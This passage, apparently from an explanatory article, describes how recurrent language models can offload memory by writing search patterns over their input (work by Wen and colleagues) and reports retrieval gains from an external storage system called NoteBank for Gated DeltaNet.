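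A model can also leave the information in the text and search for it. Wen and colleagues let a recurrent model write a search pattern. An ordinary program then runs the search over everything the model has read and adds the match to the end of the text. Every model they trained this way was almost perfect on the tree problem. A search that only returns what followed a given token is not enough. If every second token is the same marker, searching for what followed the marker always returns the same item. A pattern that can skip a given number of tokens solves this. Wen and colleagues offer the method as a way to understand the bottleneck, because no training data exist for using it on general text.

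NoteBank, an external storage system from October 2026, raised Gated DeltaNet's mean retrieval accuracy at one million tokens from 1.7% to 70.3%. The recurrent state can stay the same size in such a system, but the external storage must still grow with the input if it has to preserve arbitrary details.
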